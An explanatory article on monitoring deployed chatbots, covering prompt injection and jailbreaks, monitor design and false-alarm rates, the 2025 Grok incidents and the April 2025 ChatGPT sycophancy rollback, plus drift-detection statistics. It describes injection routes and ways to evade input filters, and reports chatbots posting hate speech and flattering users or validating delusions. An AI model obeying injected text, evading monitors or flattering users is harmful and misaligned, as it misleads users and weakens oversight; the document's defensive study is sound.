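# Detecting abnormal chatbot behaviour and preventing the manipulation of deployed chatbots

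## How a deployed chatbot works and how it goes wrong

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies now offer run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue any passage it receives. Usually one organisation, the developer, trains the model and another, the deployer, offers the chatbot to the public. If a shop pays to use OpenAI's model to answer its customers, the shop is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

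A chatbot behaves abnormally when a reply, or a pattern of replies, falls outside what the deployer intended or differs from the system's earlier behaviour. This can happen because the developer or deployer changed something without foreseeing the effects, or because someone manipulated the system. Either can lead to the same bad reply, so finding the cause requires knowing how the system produces its replies.

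### The path of one message

Suppose a customer on a kitchen appliance shop's website asks the chatbot whether she can return a kettle after opening the box. The web page sends her question to the shop's server, along with something that identifies her session or account. The server puts the system prompt before her question. This prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model, such as to answer only questions about the shop's products, be brief and never promise a refund. The server also adds the earlier turns of the conversation, searches a store of documents for passages about returns, and includes the best matches.

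This last step is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is attractive because the deployer can change the information the system uses without retraining the model, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This also makes the document store a source of errors. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and someone forgets to delete the old page, the chatbot may still tell customers they have 30 days, even though every part of it works as designed.

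The server sends the bundle to the model, often over the internet to the developer's own machines. The model produces a reply piece by piece. An output filter may then check it, using either a fixed rule (such as no credit-card numbers) or a classifier, a separate model that scores text for a defined kind of harm. The web page displays the reply, and the server writes the exchange to a log. In some applications, the reply also fills in part of a web page or becomes a command that another program runs without a person checking it. A flaw in the surrounding software can then do as much damage as a flaw in the model, so a security review examines the whole application.

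The deployer doesn't control, or even know, everything in the bundle. OpenAI (2025) notes in its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, that it may insert its own system messages, and that the companies renting the model may not know about them. Users typically see neither these messages nor the deployer's instructions. A very long ChatGPT conversation can also exceed what the model can process, and the oldest part then drops out, possibly without the user noticing. If a chatbot stops following a rule the user set an hour ago, the rule may no longer be in the text the model receives.

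### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the shop's system prompt, the returns policy and the customer's question as a single string. *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a software library that runs language models, explains how this string is made. A programmer supplies a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. A template joins them into one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and adds marker tokens to show who is speaking. In the worked example, the system message asks for the style of a pirate, the user asks a question, and the model continues the sequence with a pirate's answer. If the programmer leaves off the last marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Two models trained from the same base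 model can use different markers. The division into turns is a convention that the model learned in training, and no mechanism enforces it.

Engineers have fixed a similar weakness in older technologies. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a new signalling standard in the 1980s solved this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, where an attacker types a command into a form field that should hold a name. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance what is command and what is content, so that nothing a visitor types can run.

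Language models do not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction. He thinks it quite possible that programmers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

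How badly do models confuse the two? Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the question into a measurement. Take a model $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$, and a probe $x$, which is a short extra request. Put the probe first among the data and then among the instructions, and compare what comes out:

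$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is any measure of how far apart two output distributions are, and the expectation averages over many triples. The score is zero for a model that simply joins its two inputs into one, because it behaves the same whichever input contains the probe, and high for a model that never acts on anything in the data.

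That average can't be computed exactly, so the team used an approximate score. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the paragraph ends with a probe, a request for the name for a group of crows. The answer, "murder", would rarely appear in a sentiment analysis, so its presence shows that the model acted on the request. The score is based on the tests where the answer appears when the probe is given as an instruction, and it is the share of those tests where the answer doesn't appear when the probe is part of the data. If the answer appears in 80 of 100 tests with the probe as an instruction, and in 60 of those 80 it also appears with the probe as data, the score is 20 out of 80, or 25%. In the crows test, Google's small Gemma models only judged the sentiment, while Microsoft's Phi-3 judged the sentiment and then answered the question.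 Across the full set of 9,160 tests, no model separated instructions from data well. Careful prompting and extra training either didn't help much or made the models less useful.

Those models date from 2024, so their exact scores are of little use in judging today's models. Developers have since worked on teaching models which sources' instructions to prioritise. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source: fixed rules at the top, then OpenAI's own system messages, then the company that built the application, then the user, then defaults that context alone can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a training set for this ranking. According to the Model Spec, however, the models in use do not yet fully match this intended behaviour. David C's objection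 also still applies, because this kind of training adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

He concludes that ordinary code, rather than the model, should limit what the chatbot can do, whatever the model outputs. In a simple version of this rule that he cites, the model's privileges drop to the level of any party whose text it reads. A chatbot that reads strangers' emails would then be unable to do anything a stranger shouldn't.

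### Three causes of bad behaviour

Suppose the shop's chatbot starts telling customers that they have 365 days to return a kettle. The shop may have caused this by editing the system prompt, adding a wrong document to the document store, loosening a filter or switching to a newer model. Or the developer may have updated the model without the shop knowing. In all these cases, the customers' questions are ordinary and the fault affects many customers at once.

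Alternatively, one customer may have talked the chatbot into it. Most user manipulation is described as jailbreaking or prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions it would normally refuse. Prompt injection is text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. It is direct when the user types it, for example to override the shop's system prompt. OWASP, a non-profit software-security foundation, also counts a message that triggers odd behaviour by accident as direct injection in its risk-list entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*.

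A third party may also be responsible. For example, someone plants an instruction in a product review, the server retrieves the review as a relevant passage, and the model follows the instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. The text can also arrive in a document, a web page or a message that software altered in transit. NIST points out that the victim is often the user, who has done nothing unusual. A third party can also tamper with training data or publish a doctored model for others to build on.

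Indirect injection can also happen without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues show a simulated email assistant that was told to summarise emails and ignore any requests in them. When a co-worker emails about a team event and asks the recipient for a confirmation, the assistant sends one.

Specialists disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. OWASP classifies it that way. When an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy did the same, the programmer Simon Willison called it a mistake in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note of January 2024. One message can be both, but the remedies differ, so Willison has the better case for practical purposes. A jailbreak defeats the model's safety training, which the developer has to repair. An injection exploits the way an application mixes trusted and untrusted text, and the deployer can redesign the application.

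It is hard to say how often real attackers succeed with prompt injection. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list ranked it first for the third year running, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a ranking based only on recorded incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says few clean cases become public because security teams work hard against it. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it.

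A good first test for a single bad reply is to replay the question. An engineer asks it several times from a new account, since the same input can produce different replies. If the 365 days appear again, the first customer's persuasion did not cause the error. The engineer then removes the retrieved passages. If the error disappears, it came from the documents, and the engineer still has to find out whether a colleague or an outsider put it there.

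Drift is a change over time in how a system answers comparable inputs. It may result from a new model version, a series of small edits to the system prompt, or a document store that has slowly filled with other material, and it can occur without any single reply looking wrong. If a shop's chatbot talks more about returns in January because customers ask about them more, that reflects a change in inputs, not drift. A deployer can distinguish the two by asking the system the same set of questions every week and comparing the answers.

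### Five places to look

A monitor can check the input before it reaches the model. This is the earliest point at which to stop an attack, provided the monitor checks retrieved passages as well as what the user typed. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because the same request can be worded in endless ways. An attacker can also translate or encode a request so that the filter misses it but the model can still process it. An input monitor doesn't help against a bad update, because the users' questions stay the same.

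Output checks can catch trouble however it began, because a reply containing dangerous instructions is dangerous whether a jailbreak or a careless edit produced it. They work best when the deployer knows what the bad text looks like. For example, a program can catch a leaked system prompt by comparing each reply with the prompt. They work badly on plausible mistakes, since "365 days" reads just as well as "14 days". Some replies can be judged only alongside the question, since "yes, that's safe" may be fine or deadly depending on what the user asked. Anthropic therefore has classifiers for both questions and answers.

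As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, which a small classifier called a probe can read directly. Google DeepMind has built probes for its Gemini models. Probes add little computation because the model produces the activations anyway, and they may detect signs of a disguised request that its wording hides. However, a deployer that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to its activations, and so depends on the developer for this kind of monitoring.

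An account's history can reveal an attack that single messages conceal. NIST describes attacks that proceed over many turns, each of which looks harmless, until the model has moved well past its limits. David C suggests logging failed attempts to use the chatbot's tools, because a run of failures may be somebody refining an attack that will later work. But an attacker can spread the work over several accounts, and many public chatbots don't require a login. Account history also doesn't help when the attack comes from a poisoned web page that the chatbot reads, because the user's own history is clean.

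An operator can also monitor the whole population of conversations. This might show that the chatbot promised refunds in 2% of conversations last month and 6% this month, even though each promise looked reasonable on its own. Most drift can be detected only at this level. However, detection is slow because the share changes only after many people have received bad replies, and a handful of serious cases among a million conversations will not change it noticeably. Someone must also collect and analyse a great many private conversations.

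### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a chatbot holds one million conversations and 0.1% of them are abnormal (the base rate). There are then 1,000 abnormal conversations and 999,000 normal ones. Suppose also that a detector flags 95% of the abnormal conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones (its false-positive rate).

The detector then finds 950 of the 1,000 abnormal conversations, which sounds excellent. It also flags 1% of 999,000, or 9,990 conversations with nothing wrong in them. Of 10,940 alarms, 950 are right, about 9%. In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

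$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, $1-b$ is nearly 1 and the false-positive rate dominates. Perfect recall would lift the share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% does far more:

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Abnormal conversations missed | 50 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.7% | 48.7% |

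At two minutes per alarm, human reviewers would need about 365 hours for the first detector and 65 for the second. If the system automatically blocks flagged conversations, it turns away one innocent user in a hundred with the first detector and one in a thousand with the second.

The usual way to get fewer false alarms is to require a higher score before raising an alarm, which lets more abnormal cases through. If recall fell to 80% as a result, 44% of alarms would still be right, but the detector would miss 200 abnormal cases instead of 50. That is probably a good trade for a chatbot that gives cooking tips, but it may not be for one that discusses drug doses.

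Another option is to run a second detector on only the flagged conversations. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 900 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nine in ten would be correct. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two detectors trained on similar examples tend to misjudge the same conversations. NIST also warns that a detector built on a language model may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

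The calculation also uses numbers that an operator rarely has. Operators can count false alarms by reviewing the alarms, but the 50 missed cases are among the 989,060 conversations that raised none. That is roughly one in 20,000, so reading a few hundred at random is unlikely to find any. Operators therefore estimate recall from abnormal conversations they already know about, many of them from red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to make the system fail. A recall of 95% measured this way may not hold for attacks that the testers didn't think of.

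## Grok's abnormal posts in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which trains the model and runs the service. It has its own website, but many people use it on Musk's social network X, where a user can tag the account @grok in a post and get a public reply. Twice in 2025 these replies went badly wrong for part of a day, and both times xAI traced the fault to a change in its own system. Because the replies were public, users could see that Grok was giving others the same strange answers.

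### May: an edit to the system prompt

On May 14, 2025, a user asked Grok who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet at a basketball game. Grok replied that the post was about South African politics. Another user asked about a video of a small pig and got a paragraph on "white genocide", the false claim that there is a campaign to kill white people in South Africa. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports both exchanges and describes hours of similar replies to questions about memes and Linux software.

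xAI later put the cause at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. In a statement that Gizmodo (2025) quoted, the company wrote that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That would explain the pig, because an order in the system prompt reaches the model with every question.

According to PinkNews' *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025), Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at The New York Times, spotted the pattern that Wednesday, though other users may have seen it first. He found Grok raising the subject under posts about Manchester United players, American football and somebody's selfies. Fortune (2025) wrote that users had noticed it "over the last few days", which would place the first odd replies before the edit, but this is probably loose wording. The AI Incident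 Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists 22 reports under *Incident 1072*, and those from Wired, Ars Technica and The Verge all date the replies to Wednesday.

By that afternoon Grok had stopped making the posts, and most of them had disappeared. The Decoder reported that xAI had restored the previous version of the prompt. The company first commented publicly on Thursday evening, more than a day later, and Neowin noted that it didn't disclose who had made the edit. Some of Grok's replies had already mentioned an instruction to take the claims seriously. A chatbot's account of its instructions is weak evidence because the model can make one up, but this one was consistent with what xAI later admitted.

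xAI had given a similar explanation three months before. In February Grok stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as the biggest sources of misinformation on X, and a co-founder blamed one employee who had acted without permission. By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit got around it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company now promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review. It also promised a team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems didn't catch. So xAI already had automated monitoring of some kind in May, and either it missed the fault or nobody acted on it in time.

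### July: discarded instructions return

By xAI's account, the second failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, with an update to code that runs before the chatbot. The update added discarded instructions to the model's input. On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI observed bad replies that morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also reports that text replies seemed to stop on Tuesday afternoon. The Grok account acknowledged the posts that night. Late on Friday xAI apologised and published an explanation, much of which is in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

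To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran what they called ablations, removing one part of the system and repeating the test to see whether the bad behaviour went away. They traced it to three instructions: to tell it like it is and not fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, these instructions led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

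That account is specific and plausible, but incomplete. xAI had already edited the public prompt over the weekend of July 5 and 6, before the update. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* includes a reply from that weekend in which Grok agreed that Jewish executives put subversive themes into Hollywood films. Users were therefore seeing antisemitic replies at least a day before the change that xAI blamed, and about two days before xAI says it observed any. The company's wording also doesn't make clear whether a monitor or the public outcry alerted it on Tuesday.

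Musk's explanation of the fault seemed to conflict with xAI's. The company had called it "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted by The Hill. In a July 12 post printed by Maginative, Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the trained model underneath the chatbot. The two explanations may both be partly right, since a model may have learned offensive material in training that it rarely produces until an instruction elicits it. In that case, removing three lines of instructions would stop the posts without removing the model's underlying tendency to produce them.

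The better-known failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which launched on Twitter in March 2016, had a different cause. Within about a day, users had worked together to draw racist posts out of Tay, partly by getting it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline. No faulty update was involved, and reverting to an earlier version would not have helped because it would have had the same weakness. Users also contributed to Grok's July failure. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and Musk said that it had been too compliant. But by xAI's own account, the goading worked as well as it did because of instructions that xAI had supplied and could remove.

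### How the remedies worked

Of the promises made in May, the one to publish prompts has the best-documented record. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, found in November that xAI regularly released the prompts for several Grok products. Anthropic also published prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published none for their leading systems. Because Grok's prompts were public, journalists could read a new line on the weekend before the July failure that told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and could connect it with the replies people were getting.

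Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not fearing to offend, which xAI blamed for the July posts, never appeared in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that publishing by hand was inadequate and that the published file should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a prompt. Even automatic updates might not have been enough, because if code elsewhere added the old instructions, the file could have matched the approved prompt but differed from the text that reached the model. It is safer to log the complete bundle when the server sends it.

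Reviewing prompt changes has the same gap. Requiring a colleague to approve each prompt edit would have prevented the May failure, if nobody could get around the requirement. It wouldn't prevent a change to other code from bringing back old prompt text.

xAI had promised the monitoring team less than eight weeks before the July failure. If the company noticed the bad replies before noon on July 8, it took at least three hours to switch the bot off. Later that month, xAI reported problems that it said it had spotted itself. One was an after-effect of the July failure. When asked for its surname, the new Grok 4 model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and used it, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) quoted. xAI adjusted the prompts and posted the details on GitHub.

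The next large failure began in late December 2025, when users asked Grok to alter real photos of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share of sexualised images at 65%. A rate that high is easy to notice, so the delay in stopping it more likely came from deciding that it was a fault and that somebody should act.

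Two smaller incidents followed in August 2026. Users used prompt injection to make Grok repeat false and violent statements about Musk, planting the statements in text that it would read on X. X deleted the posts and banned some of the accounts, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no formal statement from xAI, only Grok's own explanation. In the same month, some users of Grok's website received paragraphs of gibberish. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, relayed TechCrunch's report that users had noticed this on a Wednesday morning. On Thursday the Grok account was still telling users that the official status page showed every service fully operational. Such pages normally record whether servers respond, so they would count a server that sends gibberish as working.

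None of these incidents suggests that round-the-clock monitoring helped xAI detect faults before its users did. The evidence is skewed, however, because a fault that the team caught within ten minutes would probably never have made the news.

### Catching a sudden change

A fault that starts with an update is easier to catch than most, because engineers know when to look. They can keep a fixed list of test questions and run it after every change, before any user sees the result. If a fault affects a share $q$ of replies, then $k$ independent questions reveal it at least once with probability

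$$1-(1-q)^k$$

In May the fault affected so many replies that a handful of questions would have been enough to detect it. At $q=50\%$, ten questions catch the fault 99.9% of the time. At $q=2\%$, a hundred questions catch it 87% of the time and two hundred catch it 98% of the time. The formula assumes that the questions resemble real use. In July Grok was copying the tone of hostile threads, so a list of polite questions, each asked on its own, might have missed the problem. The list therefore needs to include some hostile threads. xAI's ablations were in effect this kind of test, but xAI ran them only after the update had gone live.

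The next precaution is a staged release, in which the new version answers only a small part of the traffic at first. For example, a chatbot might send 10,000 replies an hour, of which 0.2% normally touch on some sensitive topic, and a faulty update might raise this to 2%. If the update goes to 1% of traffic, it produces 100 replies in the first hour, with two on the topic, which is too few to prove much. At 10% of traffic, it produces 1,000 replies, with about 20 on the topic, where the old version would have produced two. That difference is conclusive, and the update has caused 20 bad replies instead of the 200 that a full release would have caused. The old version also keeps answering everyone else, so the engineers can compare the two versions over the same hour, when the news is the same.

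After full release, a control chart takes over. Factories have used these charts for about a century to notice when a machine slips out of adjustment. The operator plots a measurement at regular intervals and draws a limit beyond which chance is an unlikely explanation. Here the measurement is the share of each hour's replies that touch on the topic. If the normal share is $p$ and the hour has $n$ replies, the share varies by chance with a standard error of

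$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.002\times 0.998}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.00045$$

or about 0.045 percentage points. In counts, a normal hour has about 20 such replies, give or take four or five. A jump to 2% means 200 replies and lies about 40 standard errors out. Chance doesn't do that.

Where should the limit go? Charts traditionally use three standard errors. But an operator who tracks a thousand topics makes a thousand comparisons an hour, and, as with any detector of rare events, false alarms pile up. If every topic has the same normal rate of 0.2%, the two limits below compare as follows:

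| Limit | Replies on the topic that trigger an alarm | False alarms with one topic | False alarms with 1,000 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | 34 in an hour | One every 15 days | Two or three an hour |
| 5 standard errors | 43 in an hour | One every 20 years or so | One every 8 days |

The stricter limit makes almost no difference here, since a jump to 200 replies easily exceeds either one. Grok's real traffic would make the jump even easier to detect. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million requests to Grok on X in the last week of August 2025 and found that it answered about 62% of requests over three months. Those figures imply roughly 26,000 replies an hour. At that volume, Grok would normally post about nine replies on such a topic in ten minutes, and 87 if the topic's share jumped to 2% of replies. Grok's traffic may have been lower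 in May, but the fault also affected far more than 2% of replies.

The arithmetic assumes that replies are independent, which isn't true on a social network. In the week of the May failure, the Trump administration welcomed white South Africans as refugees. Users therefore had good reason to ask about South Africa, and a simple count of replies mentioning it would have risen even if Grok had been working normally. A better measure is the share of replies that raise the topic when neither the question nor the thread does. News hardly affects that share, and Grok's reply to the pig video would have counted towards it.

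Automatic rollback software can restore the last good version when the chart crosses its limit, without waiting for a person to act. It works only if the operator stores and restores the prompt, code, filters and model version together. In July, restoring an earlier prompt file would have done nothing if the old instructions were coming through other code. Rollback also leaves the bad posts online, and xAI had to delete those separately. A false alarm may undo a harmless update, or occasionally a useful safety fix, but engineers can release either one again the next day.

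The chart can miss a slow change if the operator keeps recalculating the normal rate from recent replies, because the limit then rises along with the fault. It also misses topics that nobody tracks, and few people would have thought to track South African farm murders before May 2025. A general measure, such as the share of replies unrelated to the question, can catch some of these cases. A chart of topics also can't show a change of opinion. Grok criticised the myth of Jewish control of Hollywood before xAI edited the public prompt on the weekend of July 5 and 6, and endorsed the myth afterwards. Both replies were on the same topic, so the operator would have needed a classifier that scores what a reply claims about the topic.

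A fault that affects only a small group of users can also go unnoticed in the overall figures. TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the gibberish of August 2026, and the affected users it spoke to were using a version called Grok Lite. Suppose such a version carries 1% of the traffic and a tenth of its replies turn to nonsense. In the invented example above, that would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall share, or about two standard errors, which is too little to trigger the alarm. A separate chart for that version would show the share rising from 0.2% to about 10% within the hour.

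## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

According to xAI, both of Grok's failures in 2025 came from text in the model's input, which engineers could remove. By contrast, ChatGPT began flattering users in late April 2025 because OpenAI had retrained its underlying model, GPT-4o. None of the new version's replies looked as odd as Grok's paragraph on South African politics in response to a video of a pig, and the model had done well on most of OpenAI's tests before release.

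This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT uncritically praised virtually any idea and supported outright delusions. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI explained the update briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on the night of April 29, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. According to the second, the release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt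 to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

The Sunday edit made it harder for outsiders to diagnose the fault. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt, compared it with the one in use after the rollback, and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI attributed the flattery to training, so the changes he found may have been part of the repair.

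### What OpenAI changed in training

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to prompts, and OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals. One signal may reflect whether the reply is correct, another whether users like it. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

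A small shift in weights can have this effect. In the invented example below, a candid reply and a flattering one each receive a score from the main signal and another from user feedback. With the same scores, training favours the candid reply when feedback has a weight of 20% and the flattering one when it has a weight of 40%.

| | Main signal | User feedback | Total with 20% on feedback | Total with 40% on feedback |
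|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Unlike xAI with Grok, OpenAI didn't report removing the changes one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributed.

### Why most of the tests looked good

OpenAI's checks on each new version of GPT-4o included offline evaluations and safety evaluations. The offline evaluations ran the model on stored prompts before any user saw it, and measured things like mathematics, coding and chat quality. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

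OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up rates, preferences and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. However, OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data, and such models tend to do well in tests that count thumbs-ups, so the test was prone to miss mostly the same problems as the training.

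Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it felt slightly off, but they described problems with its tone and style, not sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its quantitative test results than to their impressions, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that OpenAI's own Model Spec has a whole section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic. Even so, OpenAI hadn't built a release test for sycophancy.

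OpenAI changed its release process in response. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (confidently making things up) can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to testers' judgement, offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and publish notes on even subtle updates. It had expected few people to notice the April update and hadn't announced it in advance.

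### Measuring drift

The simplest way to measure drift is to repeat a fixed list of questions. If each question has one right answer, the operator only needs to ask them all several times, with the same settings and system prompt, and compare the share of correct answers before and after an update.

Flattery has no answer key, so somebody has to grade it. A person or a second model reads each reply and applies a written standard, such as "praises the plan without mentioning its main flaw". A useful design shows the chatbot the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the plan gets better marks when the user wrote it, the difference is a measure of flattery. Suppose an operator grades 200 replies from each version and the share of flattering ones rises from 10% to 20%. The standard error of the difference is

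$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{200}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

so the rise is nearly three standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The weak point is the grader. If the second model also prefers agreeable text, it may mark flattery as helpfulness.

Graded evaluations detect only the problems they were designed to test for, and OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 did not cover sycophancy. The two-sample test, a more general statistical tool, checks whether two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source. The operator doesn't have to specify in advance what kind of change to look for.

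### A test for any difference

One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Imagine scoring every reply by some rule, for example one point for each exclamation mark, and comparing the average score before and after an update. Some rules show no difference and others show a large one. The MMD is the largest difference in averages that any rule in a chosen family can produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, work with its square, which a program can calculate without searching through the rules. It needs only a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two replies are:

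$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z)$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent replies from the old system $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent replies from the new system $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set of replies, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If nothing has changed, replies are on average as similar between the sets as within them, so the terms cancel.

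Gao and colleagues got their best results with a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. In a toy example, each word is a token and similarity is the share of positions that match. The old chatbot answers a question about a user's plan with "This might fail" and "This may fail", and the new one answers with "This is brilliant" and "That is brilliant". Two of the three words match within each pair, so both averages are 2/3. The four comparisons across the pairs give 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 0, which average 1/6. The estimate is therefore 2/3 + 2/3 − 2/6 = 1.

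To judge whether 1 is a high result, the test pools all four replies, splits them into two new pairs and repeats the calculation. If the update changed nothing, the original split shouldn't stand out. The other two possible splits both give −0.5 (an estimate can fall below zero, though the true value can't). The original split gives the highest result, but it would have a one-in-three chance of doing so even if nothing had changed, so four replies are too few to show a change. With ten replies in each set, there are 184,756 ways to split them, and a program tries perhaps a thousand at random. If fewer than 5% of those splits score as high as the original, the operator concludes that the system has changed. With several prompts, the program compares only replies to the same prompt.

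To test this method, Gao and colleagues altered five open models. Some copies were quantized, which means the model's numbers were stored at lower precision to save money. Others carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-made. Each test used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Power is the share of real changes that a test detects, equivalent to recall. Power was much lower for the mildest form of quantization.

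The team also retrained one model on computer code, then tested it on the Wikipedia snippets. The test still detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. An operator's fixed list of prompts can therefore reveal retraining on a subject the list doesn't cover.

In the summer of 2024 they tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints, the internet addresses through which companies rent out a model. Nine companies were offering versions of Meta's Llama, and the team could compare these with the original because Meta publishes it. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed detectably from the original's. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

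### Watching a rented model

A deployer that rents a closed model has no published original to compare it with, but it can save replies from the day it approved the system and test new ones against them. Doing this often is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token back and records these numbers. They vary slightly between identical requests, partly because other customers' requests share the same machines. The method therefore collects several samples, averages each token's value, and runs a permutation test on the differences between the old and new averages.

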